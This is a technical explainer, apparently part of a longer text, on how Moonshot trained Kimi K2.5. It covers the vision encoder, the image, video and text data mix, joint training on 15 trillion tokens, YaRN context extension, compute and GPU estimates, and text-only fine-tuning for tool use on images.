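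Moonshot doesn't explain why it dropped the contrastive loss for K2.5 or report a comparison of the two recipes. One likely reason is that the caption loss trains the encoder to supply a language model with many detailed vectors, as it must in K2.5, while the contrastive loss trains it to produce a single summary vector. Dropping the contrastive loss also removes the text encoder from training. MoonViT-3D still benefits from SigLIP's contrastive training because it started from SigLIP's weights.

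### The cost of the small model

Moonshot writes that the step with Moonlight took very little computation, and a rough estimate supports this. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter to process a token, and another two to carry the error back to its input. Updating the model's weights would take two more, but they were fixed in this step. For one trillion tokens, Moonlight therefore needed about $4 \times 2.8 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{12} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{22}$ operations. K2, with 32.6 billion active parameters, would have needed about $1.3 \times 10^{23}$, almost twelve times as many.

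Both figures are small compared with the joint training on 15 trillion tokens that followed, which by the same rule took about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Moonlight's computation in the encoder stage was about 0.4% of that, and K2's would have been about 4.5%, excluding the encoder's own computation in both cases. The saving in memory may have mattered more in practice. At two bytes each, Moonlight's parameters take up about 32 gigabytes and fit on one of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres. K2's take up about 2 terabytes and require at least 26 of these processors just to store them.

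The encoder learned to produce vectors for a language model that K2.5 doesn't contain, so those vectors may have suited K2 less well. Moonshot hasn't published a test of this. Joint training could later have removed any mismatch, because it updated the encoder together with K2.

DeepSeek later used a small language model in the same way. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek first trained its encoder contrastively, with SigLIP's loss, on about 47 billion image-text pairs. It then connected the encoder to a 4-billion-parameter MoE model, trained the encoder on 236 billion tokens of captions, charts and transcriptions, and discarded the MoE model. Higher resolution in the contrastive stage brought notable gains at first, but these contributed little to the final model. This fits the view that an encoder can learn fine detail later, from predicting text.

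Moonshot later trained a new encoder for *Kimi K3*, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, using next-token prediction and starting from random weights instead of SigLIP. Study notes by Diogenes / Oratis, also titled *Kimi K3*, summarise Moonshot's comparison of the two starting points. The encoder that started from SigLIP had larger gradients with frequent spikes throughout joint training, and the new one matched it on visual tests. SigLIP gave MoonViT-3D a head start, but with as much data as Moonshot had by the time of K3, an encoder could evidently do as well without it.

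## The image, video and text data

Once it had a working encoder, Moonshot trained the encoder and K2 together on about 15 trillion more tokens of text, images and video. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* spends about a page on this data, describing the kinds used and what most of them were for, but gives almost no quantities. Moonshot's reports on earlier models describe some of the methods in more detail, though the company may have changed those methods since.

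During this training, the model predicts the text that follows each image, so what it learns from an image depends on the text paired with it. The same photo of a street could come with a caption, a transcription of the shop signs or the coordinates of every bicycle, and the model would learn a different skill from each.

### Text, with more code

The text comes from the same four domains as K2's: web pages, code, mathematics and knowledge (textbooks, research papers and other academic material). Moonshot calls the share of visual data "moderate", so text probably made up most of the 15 trillion tokens.

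*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes the text filters, which Moonshot developed for an older model and has mostly kept. Fixed rules remove obvious junk. A small, fast classifier called FastText estimates a document's quality from its words. A similarity check removes near-copies, which are common on the web, so that the model doesn't read the same text many times. A language model also scores documents, which takes more computation but can catch faults that the simpler filters miss.

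The main change from K2's mix is a higher weight on code. Moonshot greatly expanded its collection of whole repositories, which contain all the files of a software project. A single file may call a function that is defined in another file, and a repository includes both. Moonshot also added more issues (reports of faults and requests for changes), code reviews and commit histories, which record each change to a project. One training example might start with an issue about a calendar that crashes on 29 February, continue with the code change that fixes it, and end with a reviewer's request for a test. Predicting the fix from the issue is very close to a coding agent's work, and Moonshot says the data improves the model's ability to write patches and tests. Moonshot doesn't report a training run without the extra code, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

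Most repositories would not have fit in one training sequence at this stage. Moonshot used sequences of about 4,000 tokens, enough for roughly 400 lines of code, so the model could learn links between a few short files at most. In the last stage of pretraining, sequences of up to 262,144 tokens could hold a medium-sized project.

K2.5's text probably also includes passages rewritten by a language model, since Moonshot reused most of K2's data pipelines. In the method described in *Kimi K2*, a program cuts a long document into pieces of about 256 tokens, because a language model that rewrites a long document all at once tends to shorten it and lose information. The model rewrites the pieces in order, with the surrounding text as context. The program then joins the pieces and checks that each rewritten passage still means the same as the original.

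K2's test of rewriting on SimpleQA included a third setup, in which the model made ten passes over a single rewritten version. It scored 27.4%, compared with 23.8% for the original text and 28.9% for ten different rewritings. About 70% of the gain therefore came from rewriting the text once, so varied wording can't be the whole reason the method worked. The rewritten text may have stated the facts more clearly, or in a form closer to the questions.

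### Limits on repetition

Moonshot limited how many times K2.5 trained on each source. The K2.5 report doesn't explain why, but the K2 report gives a likely reason. A model learns less from each further pass over the same text, and each pass raises the risk of overfitting, in which the model memorises its training data and performs worse on new text.

The limit also restricts how much weight a small source can have. If source $i$ contains $D_i$ tokens and makes up a share $w_i$ of a training run of $N$ tokens, the model reads it

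$$e_i = \frac{w_i N}{D_i}$$

times. Suppose Moonshot had 50 billion tokens of good code reviews and wanted them to make up 2% of 15 trillion. The model would have to read them six times. With a limit of three passes, their share could not exceed 1%. Beyond that point, Moonshot could give code reviews more weight only by finding more of them, which fits its decision to add new data along with changing the proportions.

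It is unclear whether the limit includes passes over the data during K2's own pretraining. If it doesn't, the language model could have been trained on some sources up to the limit for K2 and then up to the limit again for K2.5.

### Seven kinds of visual data

Moonshot sorts its visual data into seven categories. It hasn't published samples, so the examples in this table are illustrations based on its descriptions.

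| Category | What one example might contain | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | A photo, then "A yellow tram climbs a steep street in Lisbon" | Connecting what is in an image with words |
| Interleaved | A bicycle-repair tutorial with a photo after each step | Relating several images to each other and to a longer text |
| OCR | A scanned invoice, then its full text | Reading text in images |
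| Knowledge | A textbook page with a geometry diagram, then the proof | Understanding diagrams and academic subjects |
| Perception | A photo of a kitchen and the word "cups", then the coordinates of a box around each cup | Locating objects precisely |
| Video | A clip of a football match, then a description of each event with its time | Following movement and long sequences of events |
| Agent | A task and a screenshot of a settings menu, then the next click | Operating software |

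A captioning model can write a full description of every picture, while the alt text on a web page is often short or only loosely related to the image. Moonshot still set strict limits on the share of machine-written captions to reduce hallucination, the tendency of models to state things that aren't true. The *Kimi-VL Technical Report* attributes the risk to a lack of real-world knowledge. A captioning model that doesn't recognise a particular bridge may leave out its name or guess a wrong one, while the person who posted the photo probably knew it. K2.5 is trained to predict the caption whether or not it is correct, so it would learn the wrong name and perhaps also the habit of guessing. Kimi-VL had the same limit on machine-written descriptions of long videos.

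Interleaved data comes from books, web pages and tutorials. The Kimi-VL team found that it also helped preserve the model's language ability, probably because these documents contain long stretches of ordinary prose. The team added a step to restore the correct order of the images and text. If a tutorial's photos were out of order, the model could learn to connect instructions with the wrong pictures.

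The OCR data covers many languages, dense layouts and multi-page documents. For Kimi-VL, Moonshot also collected handwriting, and rotated, distorted and recoloured the images so that the model could read imperfect scans. When an image is altered, any coordinates in its text may need to change too. For example, if a photo is mirrored, a box that spanned 10% to 30% of the way across must move to between 70% and 90%. The software that loads K2.5's training data keeps coordinates correct when it alters an image.

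Knowledge data starts from academic material. A layout parser separates each page into headings, paragraphs, formulas and figures, so that a diagram stays with the text that explains it. Kimi-VL's knowledge data followed a fixed list of subjects to keep it balanced, and included geometry diagrams chosen to teach visual reasoning.

Moonshot's video data ranges from short clips that require close attention to movement to recordings more than an hour long. As with repositories, sequence length limits what the model can learn from the long recordings at first. Even with frames averaged in groups of four, a sequence of 4,096 tokens holds at most 64 frames of 448 × 448 pixels, with no room left for text. Moonshot lists long video only in the last stage of pretraining.

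Agent data consists of screenshots and records of actions on desktop computers, phones and websites, including demonstrations by people. Each record shows the screen before each step and the click or keystroke that followed, which is much more compact than a video of the whole session. To collect this data for Kimi-VL, Moonshot ran large numbers of virtual machines (simulated computers) and used simple rules to explore software and save the screenshots and actions. It also gathered pictures of icons to teach the model their meanings. For tasks with several steps, people demonstrated the actions and a model wrote the reasoning for them.

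### Science problems, rendered code and outlines

Moonshot built several more specialised sets within this corpus. One contains science, technology, engineering and mathematics problems, from school to university level. Some came directly from the web. Others began as explanatory pages without a question, which a language model turned into problems after seeing a few example conversions in its prompt. For instance, a page might explain how a lens forms an image, with a diagram showing a focal length of 10 centimetres and an object 30 centimetres away. The model could turn this into a question about where the image forms and supply the answer, 15 centimetres behind the lens. K2.5 then has to read the two distances from the diagram and calculate the answer, rather than just read an explanation. This method can produce a lot of practice material, but the language model can also write wrong answers.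 Moonshot says it applied strict quality control to all its visual data, but doesn't explain how it checked these answers.

Another set pairs code with a picture of what the code produces. The code is in several formats, including HTML and React for web pages and SVG for drawings. A program renders the code and takes a screenshot, and K2.5 can learn to predict the code from the picture. These pairs are also machine-made, but they avoid the main weakness of machine-written captions because the code always matches the picture it produced. The model learns, for example, how the position of a button depends on the code that places it. Such pairs probably contributed to K2.5's ability to rebuild a website from a video of it, which Moonshot demonstrated at launch.

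For perception, Moonshot added to boxes and single points a task it calls contour-level segmentation, in which the model traces an object's outline. It cites *Towards Pixel-Level VLM Perception via Simple Points Prediction* (2026) by Tianhui Song, who also worked on K2.5, and colleagues. In K2.5's later reinforcement learning, the model answers such tasks with a polygon, so the pretraining examples probably also give the outline as a list of points. This format suits a model that can only write text, because a polygon with 40 corners takes 80 numbers, while marking every pixel of a 448 by 448 image as inside or outside the object would take 200,704 values.

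A polygon is less exact than a full map of pixels, especially for thin or intricate shapes. *Youtu-VL* (2026), a paper on another vision-language model, includes prompts for the same kind of task, such as outlining a named object with points. It warns that the number of points limits precision and recommends locating the object first. But even a rough outline gives more information than a box. A box around a bicycle contains a good deal of background, which the model must distinguish from the bicycle to draw an outline.

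### What Moonshot doesn't disclose

The K2.5 report leaves out most of what another developer would need to rebuild the corpus.

| Subject | What the K2.5 report discloses |
|---|---|
| Vision ratio | Constant and "moderate"; no figure |
| Size of each category | Nothing |
| Limit on machine-written captions | "Strict"; no figure |
| Limit on repeated passes | Exists for each source; no figure |
| Named sources | Cites four public datasets; describes the rest only by type |
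| Licences | Nothing |
| Check for test questions in the training data | None described |

Moonshot hasn't disclosed K2.5's vision ratio, the most important missing number for assessing its case for early fusion. If the ratio was 10%, which did best in Moonshot's experiment, 15 trillion tokens would include 1.5 trillion visual ones, equivalent to about 5.9 billion images of 448 by 448 pixels. At 30%, there would be three times as many. In 2025, Moonshot did report that multimodal data made up as much as 40% of Kimi-VL's joint training. K2.5's ratio can't be worked out from that figure, because Kimi-VL's share rose during training and probably also included the text that came with the images.

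Experiments with open data suggest that the missing proportions matter more than the filters. For *DataComp-VLM*, Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026) collected 160 datasets with 6 trillion tokens of captions, interleaved documents, text alone, and instructions with responses. They trained models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, varying both the filters and the mix, and found that the mix mattered more. Instruction-heavy mixes improved more with scale than caption-heavy ones, and the gap widened in larger runs. With the best mix, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.6% on 33 tests, 5.4 points more than with the best earlier open dataset.

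Moonshot's run was 75 times as long as the longest of these and started from a far stronger language model, so the best mix for K2.5 may well have been different. But *DecoupleMix* (2026), which proposes a way to divide a training budget among datasets, also cites earlier evidence that the shares of captions, interleaved documents and text-only data materially affect the result. It points to two open projects with reproducible recipes, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 and Bee.

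Moonshot is not the only developer to disclose little about its training data. EuroHPC JU's *DataComp for Vision-Language Models (DCVLM)*, a project description from the European body that awarded Farina's team supercomputer time, criticizes developers of leading models for often describing their data in limited detail. ByteDance at least gave the share of text-only data in its main training stage.

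Moonshot cites four datasets: LAION-5B and DataComp for captions, and Multimodal C4 and OBELICS for interleaved documents. It doesn't state that it trained K2.5 on them, though it used captions from datasets like LAION-5B and DataComp for Kimi-VL. NVIDIA's model card, *Kimi K2.5*, lists the labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed", and the European Open Source AI Index links to the weights of *Kimi K2* but not to any training data. Anyone can download K2.5, but outsiders can't tell whose images and text Moonshot used to train it or on what terms it obtained them.

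The lack of a contamination check makes K2.5's test scores harder to trust. A training set is contaminated if it contains questions from the tests later used to measure the model, because the model can then score well from memory. Moonshot removed duplicates from its visual data, but this only removes copies within the training set. The risk is greatest for the science problems, because Moonshot searched the web for the same kind of material that many visual reasoning tests use. If a copied question has been rewritten, a program that searches for matching words may also miss it. Moonshot's launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, says the company blocked access to Hugging Face during Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, to prevent leaks. This stopped the model from looking up answers there during the test but did not affect what it had already read in training.

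*FineVision* (2025), the open dataset that Farina and colleagues compared theirs with, used a model trained to recognise copies to turn each image into a vector. A cropped or recoloured copy still gets a vector close to the original's, so comparing vectors let the developers find and remove duplicates and test images. This kind of check could have missed a problem that Moonshot's language model rewrote around a new picture, but it would have caught direct copies. Without such a check, K2.5's scores on tests that appeared after Moonshot collected its data are more trustworthy than its scores on older tests.

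## Joint training on 15 trillion tokens

The longest stage of K2.5's training started from a K2 checkpoint and ran for 15 trillion more tokens. Moonshot trained the encoder and the language model together on sequences of 4,096 tokens and kept the share of visual data constant. A shorter stage called mid-training followed, with better data and much longer inputs.

### The starting checkpoint

In the technical report *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot describes the starting point as a "near-end" K2 checkpoint, but the model card lists K2-Base, the finished pretrained model. The report is more specific, so Moonshot probably used "K2-Base" loosely in the model card.

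Moonshot doesn't explain why it would start from an unfinished model, but one likely reason is the learning rate. According to the K2 technical report, K2's rate fell from a peak of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at the end of the main schedule and $7 \times 10^{-6}$ after the closing phase. As the rate falls, the updates get smaller and the weights settle into values that closely fit the existing data. Raising the rate again, as Keh and colleagues did for their finished model, disturbs the settled weights and can temporarily increase the loss. An earlier checkpoint's weights have settled less, which may be why their 80% checkpoint did better.

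But the argument is weaker for a checkpoint near the end. On K2's curve, the learning rate had fallen to about $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ after 15 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of its peak. Moonshot doesn't disclose the learning rate for K2.5, but it probably had to raise the rate anyway, because the model would have learned a new kind of input slowly with such small steps.

K2's closing phase may be a better reason, because it ended with training on long inputs. K2.5 went back to sequences of 4,096 tokens for its 15 trillion tokens of joint training and then had its own long-input stage, so much of the benefit of K2's long-input training would probably have been lost. Starting from a checkpoint just before the closing phase would have avoided that waste.

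Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI models, kept the learning rate high until after it had added images. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes its 560-billion-parameter model for text, images, video and speech. The rate was constant for 16 trillion tokens of text, fell slightly when Meituan added speech, and was nearly constant when it added images. Meituan then lowered it substantially for a final phase on better data.

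### One vision ratio throughout

K2's vocabulary contains only text, so K2 can't predict visual tokens. In the joint run, visual tokens are only inputs, and the loss covers the text, as it did when Moonshot trained the encoder on captions. This time, training updates the language model as well as the encoder.

Moonshot doesn't give the batch size. If it was 67 million tokens, as it was for K2, each step covered 16,384 sequences and the run took about 224,000 steps, nearly as many as K2's pretraining. The software that loads the data can change the mix during a run, but Moonshot says it kept the ratio of visual to text tokens constant.

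Moonshot calls this early fusion because the joint run included images from its first step. However, the language model had already trained on about 15.5 trillion text tokens, and it trained on 15.7 trillion more tokens afterwards, counting mid-training. Images therefore entered about halfway through its training, as in the middle schedule of Moonshot's experiment. The experiment supports including images from the beginning instead, because the middle schedule scored lower than the early one on five of six measures and its text scores dipped when the images arrived.

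A similar dip could have occurred at the start of the joint run, although Moonshot had already trained the projector, which should have softened the change. Moonshot has not published a loss curve or test scores from during the run, so it is unclear whether K2.5's text ability fell and, if so, how long it took to recover. The run was long enough for it to recover.

In its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot claims that at scale the trade-off between vision and text disappears and both improve together. Testing this would require a second model, trained from the same checkpoint on the same text but without images. Moonshot doesn't report one, and training it would have cost almost as much as the joint run. Without that comparison, any improvement in text performance could come from the trillions of additional text tokens, and the images could have helped, made no difference or slightly reduced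 the gain.

### Mid-training on longer inputs

Mid-training used 500 billion tokens and then 200 billion, and the sequence length rose from 32,768 tokens to 262,144, apparently between the two stages. The data included higher-quality text and images, long documents, long videos, reasoning problems and examples of long written reasoning. A sequence of 32,768 tokens can hold up to 512 video frames of 448 by 448 pixels, and one of 262,144 up to 4,096. K2.5's long-video tests use 2,048 frames, so only the last 200 billion tokens could have included inputs of that size.

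Long sequences take more computation per token because attention compares each token with all the tokens before it. By a rough count from K2's dimensions, attention adds about 8% to the computation the parameters require at a length of 4,096 tokens and about 63% at 32,768. At 262,144, it takes five times as much computation as the parameters. The same method reproduces the K2 report's figure of 83% more computation from doubling the attention heads at 128,000 tokens. Training on short sequences first and long ones at the end avoids most of this extra computation.

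Moonshot writes that mid-training significantly improved the model's understanding of long texts and long videos, but gives no before-and-after scores. It did far more training at this stage than Meituan, which followed a similar order.

| | Kimi K2.5 | LongCat-Flash-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Training before images | about 15.5 trillion tokens of text | 16 trillion of text, then 5.1 trillion of text and speech |
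| Main stage with images | 15 trillion | over 3 trillion |
| Vision ratio | constant, not disclosed | 25% |
| Separate phase on better data | none; part of mid-training | 330 billion |
| Training at about 32,000 tokens | 500 billion | 100 billion |
| Longest sequences | 200 billion at 262,144 | 20 billion at about 128,000 |

Meituan also describes its method as early fusion, even though it added images after about 86% of the training tokens, which would count as late fusion in Moonshot's experiment. Both companies use "early" for a model that trained on images over trillions of tokens, whether or not a long text-only phase came first.

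### How YaRN extends the input length

A model trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens usually fails on much longer ones, because its training didn't include the larger distances between tokens. Moonshot used YaRN (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) to solve this problem. The method changes how the model represents positions, so that a distance of 262,144 tokens looks more like the distances it was trained on.

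K2 represents positions with a rotary embedding, like the one in the vision encoder but with a single dimension. In each query and key, 64 numbers carry the position. The model groups them into 32 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates pair $d$ by the angle $m\theta_d$, where

$$\theta_d = b^{-2d/64}, \qquad d = 0, \dots, 31.$$

When the model compares a query at position $m$ with a key at position $n$, the result depends on the difference between their angles, $(m-n)\theta_d$, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. With a base $b$ of 50,000, the value in a copy of K2.5's configuration file on Hugging Face, the fastest-rotating pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 224,000.

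The slowest pairs cause the problem. Over 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns by less than 7 degrees, so the model learns to interpret only that small range of angles. Over 262,144 tokens, it would turn by about 421 degrees, and nearly all of those angles would be new to the model.

An earlier method, position interpolation, divides every angle by the factor $s$ by which the input grows, here 262,144 / 4,096 = 64. This keeps the slowest pair within the range covered in training. But it also slows the fastest pair from about 57 degrees per token to 0.9, which makes it hard for the model to distinguish the order of neighbouring words. Peng and colleagues report that models extended this way began to degrade beyond a factor of about 8, even after further training.

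YaRN slows only the pairs that need it. For each pair, it counts the full turns $r_d$ that the pair makes over the original length of 4,096. A pair that turns many times has passed through every angle during training, so YaRN leaves it alone. A pair that never completes a turn would reach new angles, so YaRN slows it by the full factor. Pairs in between get a mixture:

$$\theta'_d = (1-\gamma_d)\,\frac{\theta_d}{s} + \gamma_d\,\theta_d, \qquad
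\gamma_d = \begin{cases} 0 & r_d < \alpha \\ \dfrac{r_d-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha} & \alpha \le r_d \le \beta \\ 1 & r_d > \beta \end{cases}$$

For the Llama models, Peng and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 32$. K2.5's configuration file has the same values and sets $s = 64$. With these values, the nine fastest pairs keep their speed, the twelve slowest rotate 64 times more slowly, and the other eleven fall in between. The slowest pair again turns by less than 7 degrees over the whole input.

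YaRN also multiplies the attention logits by a constant, $1/t$. In a longer input, the softmax spreads its weight over more tokens, and larger logits concentrate that weight again. Peng and colleagues found by experiment that $\sqrt{1/t} = 0.1 \ln s + 1$ worked well for Llama models. With $s = 64$, this roughly doubles the logits. None of these changes adds parameters or slows the model down.

In their main experiment, Peng and colleagues extended the context of Llama 2 models from 4,096 tokens to about 128,000 with only 600 training steps, or roughly 2.5 billion tokens. The training sequences were half the final length, so the models had to extrapolate to longer inputs. Moonshot used twice the extension factor but trained on about 280 times as many tokens, some of them apparently in full-length sequences. K2.5 therefore relies much less on extrapolation to handle long inputs.

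Meituan used a simpler method, raising the base $b$ from 1 million to 5 million for sequences of 32,000 tokens and then to 10 million for 128,000. This also slows the slow pairs more than the fast ones. Peng and colleagues object that developers using this kind of method usually have to find the best base by trial and error.

### Counting the tokens and the computation

In the text of its technical report, Moonshot gives a total of about 15 trillion tokens for three training stages. Its table lists 1 trillion for the encoder, 15 trillion for joint pre-training and 0.7 trillion for mid-training, which add up to 16.7 trillion. The "15 trillion" in the text most likely refers to the joint stage alone, because Moonshot gives the same number for that stage elsewhere. K2 did not process the encoder's 1 trillion tokens, except during the brief training of the projector, so its language model trained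 on about 15.7 trillion additional tokens. Including K2's original training, the total is roughly 31 trillion.

Training that updates the language model takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For the joint stage, this gives

$$6 \times 32 \times 10^{9} \times 15 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

This formula leaves out the operations that compare tokens in attention, which matter for long sequences. The table adds a rough estimate of these operations, in units of $10^{24}$, assuming each sequence is one long document.

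| Stage | Tokens | Sequence length | Parameters | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint pre-training | 15 trillion | 4,096 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 3.16 |
| Mid-training, shorter | 500 billion | 32,768 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Mid-training, longer | 200 billion | 262,144 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Total | 15.7 trillion | | 3.07 | 0.49 | 3.56 |

Mid-training accounts for less than 5% of the tokens but about 11% of the computation. The last 200 billion tokens took more computation than the 500 billion before them. If many sequences contained several shorter documents, and attention stayed within each document, the actual amount of computation was lower.

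The vision encoder adds comparatively little compute. It would account for under 1% of the joint stage's compute if the vision ratio were 10% and all the visual data were still images. With a ratio of 30% and only video, it would account for about 8%, because the encoder processes four frames for each set of visual tokens. The table also leaves out failed runs and smaller experiments, which Moonshot doesn't report.

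Training the language model in K2.5, including K2's pretraining, took between 6 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁴ operations. Moonshot gives no figure of its own. The *Kimi K2* page from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives capability scores for K2 but no estimate of its training computation.

### Dividing the model among 256 GPUs

Moonshot trained K2.5 on NVIDIA H800 GPUs, with eight in each machine (node). An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while K2's parameters and gradients take up about 6 terabytes. Moonshot therefore divided each copy of the model among 256 GPUs, or 32 nodes, in the same way as for K2.

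Moonshot split the model in two ways. Pipeline parallelism divides the 61 layers among 16 stages, with about four layers in each. Expert parallelism divides the 384 experts of each layer among 16 GPUs, so each GPU holds 24 of them. One copy of the model therefore takes up 16 × 16 = 256 GPUs, each with about 24 gigabytes of parameters and gradients. With more nodes, Moonshot can run several copies side by side. Each copy processes a different part of the batch, and the copies then combine their gradients. Since each copy fills 32 nodes, the total number of nodes has to be a multiple of 32.

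A pipeline works like an assembly line. The software splits the batch into small pieces called micro-batches. Once the first stage has processed one micro-batch, it passes the result to the next stage and starts on another. All 16 stages can then work at the same time, but a slow stage makes the others wait.

Expert parallelism requires a lot of communication, because each token's vector has to travel to the GPUs that hold its eight experts and back. Moonshot hid the transfer time by having the GPUs do other calculations during the transfer. K2 has half as many attention heads as DeepSeek-V3, so its attention calculations finish sooner and leave less time for the transfer. Moonshot therefore used the smallest expert groups it could, with 16 GPUs each.

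Each GPU also has to store activations, the intermediate results the program uses to trace the error back. These don't fit in the remaining memory, so Moonshot discards some and recalculates them later, compresses others to 8 bits per number, and moves the rest to the node's ordinary memory.

Moonshot doesn't disclose how many GPUs it used or for how long. If each H800 averaged 350 trillion operations per second, a little over a third of its peak, the computation in the table would take about 2.8 million GPU-hours. A single group of 256 GPUs would need 15 months. Moonshot released K2.5 about six months after K2, so it must have used several groups at once. With 2,048 GPUs, for example, training would take about two months.

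### The Decoupled Encoder Process

Adding images makes it harder to keep the pipeline balanced. Developers usually put the vision encoder in the first pipeline stage, alongside the step that converts words into vectors. That stage's workload then depends on the number and size of the images in each micro-batch.

The encoder is small compared with K2 as a whole, but not compared with one of its 16 pipeline stages, where each token uses about 2 billion parameters. A visual token from a still image covers four patches, and each patch passes through the encoder's roughly 410 million parameters, which is equivalent to using another 1.6 billion. A micro-batch made up almost entirely of images would therefore increase the first stage's work by about 80%. With groups of four video frames, the work could reach four times its normal level. A text-only micro-batch would add no work. The other 15 stages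 would sometimes have to wait for the first, and the memory needed in the first stage would also vary.

For Kimi-VL, Moonshot had reduced the number of language-model layers in the first stage to leave memory for the encoder. This helps on average, but it can't adjust to each micro-batch. Doing the same for K2.5 would also have changed the division of layers that Moonshot had tuned for K2.

For K2.5, Moonshot instead took the encoder out of the pipeline. The method, which it calls the Decoupled Encoder Process, splits each training step into three parts:

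1. Every GPU holds a complete copy of the encoder. The software distributes all the images in the batch evenly, according to a measure of work such as the number of patches, so one GPU might process a large scan while another processes many small icons. The GPUs keep the final vectors, discard the intermediate results and send the vectors to the first pipeline stage.
2. K2 trains on the text and the finished image vectors with the same pipeline as in text-only training. This also produces a gradient for each image vector, which shows how the loss would change if the vector changed.
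3. The GPUs run the encoder on the images again to recover the discarded intermediate results, then use the gradients from K2 to calculate the changes to the encoder's weights.

The split doesn't change what the model learns. If $L$ stands for the loss, $V$ for the image vectors and $\phi$ for the encoder's weights, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial V}\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \phi}.$$

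K2 affects the encoder's update only through $\partial L / \partial V$, so the program can compute that update later, once it has this gradient. This works because the encoder comes first in the forward pass and last in the backward pass. An encoder in the middle of the network would interrupt the pipeline twice.

Running the encoder a second time increases its computation by about a third, but it means the GPUs don't have to store the intermediate results from 27 encoder layers while K2 trains. In a batch of 67 million tokens with a vision ratio of 10%, those results would come from about 26,000 images of 448 by 448 pixels.

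Moonshot reports that multimodal training reached 90% of the efficiency of text-only training, and calls the overhead negligible. It doesn't define efficiency. If it means tokens per second, the training took about 11% longer than text-only training would have, which could amount to roughly 300,000 GPU-hours. That is modest for adding vision, but not negligible. Unless much of the visual data was video, the encoder's computation explains only a small part of the slowdown. The rest may come from moving images and vectors between GPUs, or from GPUs waiting for each other. Moonshot also doesn't report the efficiency with the encoder in the first pipeline stage, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

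Meituan developed a very similar method for LongCat-Flash-Omni and reports that training reached more than 90% of text-only throughput. Moonshot acknowledges the similarity and describes the two projects as concurrent. The *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* also gives measurements of the imbalance during fine-tuning. The vision encoder needed between 0.08 trillion and 400 trillion operations per micro-batch, with an average of 90 trillion, while the language model averaged about 3,500 trillion. If the language model's work were divided among 16 stages, as in K2.5, each stage would have about 220 trillion operations, so the heaviest set of images would almost triple the work of the first stage.

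The two companies differ mainly in how they store the encoder. Meituan divides its vision and audio encoders among the GPUs, which saves about 3 gigabytes on each one. Moonshot keeps a full copy of its single encoder on every GPU, which is simpler and takes up less than 1 gigabyte at two bytes per parameter. Meituan also found that collecting all the image and audio vectors in one place used too much memory with long inputs, so it now transfers them in smaller portions. Moonshot also collects its vectors in the first pipeline stage, but doesn't describe how it handled the memory use with sequences of 262,144 tokens.

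## Fine-tuning on text alone

After mid-training, Moonshot used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach K2.5 to answer requests, reason and call tools. The examples contained no images, even though Moonshot wanted the model to use tools on images afterwards.

An SFT example consists of a request and a good response, which can include written reasoning and calls to tools. Suppose a user asks in which month of a sales table sales fell the most. The response might contain a plan for the comparison, a few lines of Python, the program's output and the name of the month. The model again trains by next-token prediction, but the loss usually covers only the tokens the model would have to write itself, not the request or the program's output. The model therefore learns to write the program and wait for the output instead of making it up.

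### How Moonshot made the examples

Moonshot followed the method it had used for K2. According to the technical report *Kimi K2.5*, the company generated candidate responses with K2, K2 Thinking and unpublished in-house expert models, using a separate procedure for each subject area. It combined human annotation with carefully designed prompts and checked the results in several stages. Moonshot describes the resulting dataset as large, with varied requests and complex reasoning, and says it trained the model to reason interactively and call tools precisely.

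The report doesn't give the number of examples, a breakdown by subject or the rejection rate. It also doesn't explain what the human annotators did or what the expert models were.

K2 and K2 Thinking could write only text examples, because neither accepts images. For visual examples, Moonshot had only whatever vision models were among its in-house experts, so good visual examples were probably much harder to produce than good text ones.

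### The cold-start problem

Reinforcement learning, the next stage, strengthens behaviour the model already shows at least occasionally. A pretrained vision-language model doesn't normally use tools on images, so there is almost nothing to strengthen. Moonshot calls this a cold-start problem.

Suppose a model uses a tool well on an image once in 1,000 attempts, and training samples eight attempts per problem. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is $1 - 0.999^8$, or about 0.8%. If fine-tuning first raises the rate to one in ten, the chance becomes $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%, so most problems produce at least one good attempt that training can reward.

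Developers usually solve this with visual examples. Each one needs an image, a question, a sensible sequence of tool calls and a correct answer. People write some of these, and stronger models write others. DeepEyesV2, a model that uses tools on images, has a fine-tuning set of 65,000 text and visual examples. Its developers annotated them with closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, according to *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026). Moonshot objects that such examples lack variety and often cover only simple diagrams and basic operations, such as cropping, rotating and flipping an image.

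Copying a stronger model can also teach a weaker model habits that don't suit it. *ToolVision* (2026) compared training on ordinary examples from a stronger model with training on examples matched to what the trained model could do reliably. On three tests with high-resolution images, the model trained on the ordinary examples scored 8 to 17 points lower, even though it used its tools more. It cropped the image on 54% to 74% of questions, compared with 35% to 41% for the other model, and made two to three times as many tool calls.

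### Replacing image tools with Python

Moonshot fine-tuned the model only on text examples, a method it calls zero-vision SFT. Python code replaces special image tools. The code runs in IPython, an interactive version of Python that keeps its variables between steps, so the model can inspect one result before writing the next step.

This can work without images because Python represents an image as a grid of numbers, so cropping means selecting some of the grid's rows and columns. To estimate the size of a dark object on a light background, a program can turn every pixel black or white (binarization) and count the black ones. A model that has learned from text examples to open a file, select part of a table and count values can already do most of the necessary steps. Code also allows far more operations than a fixed set of tools for cropping and rotating.

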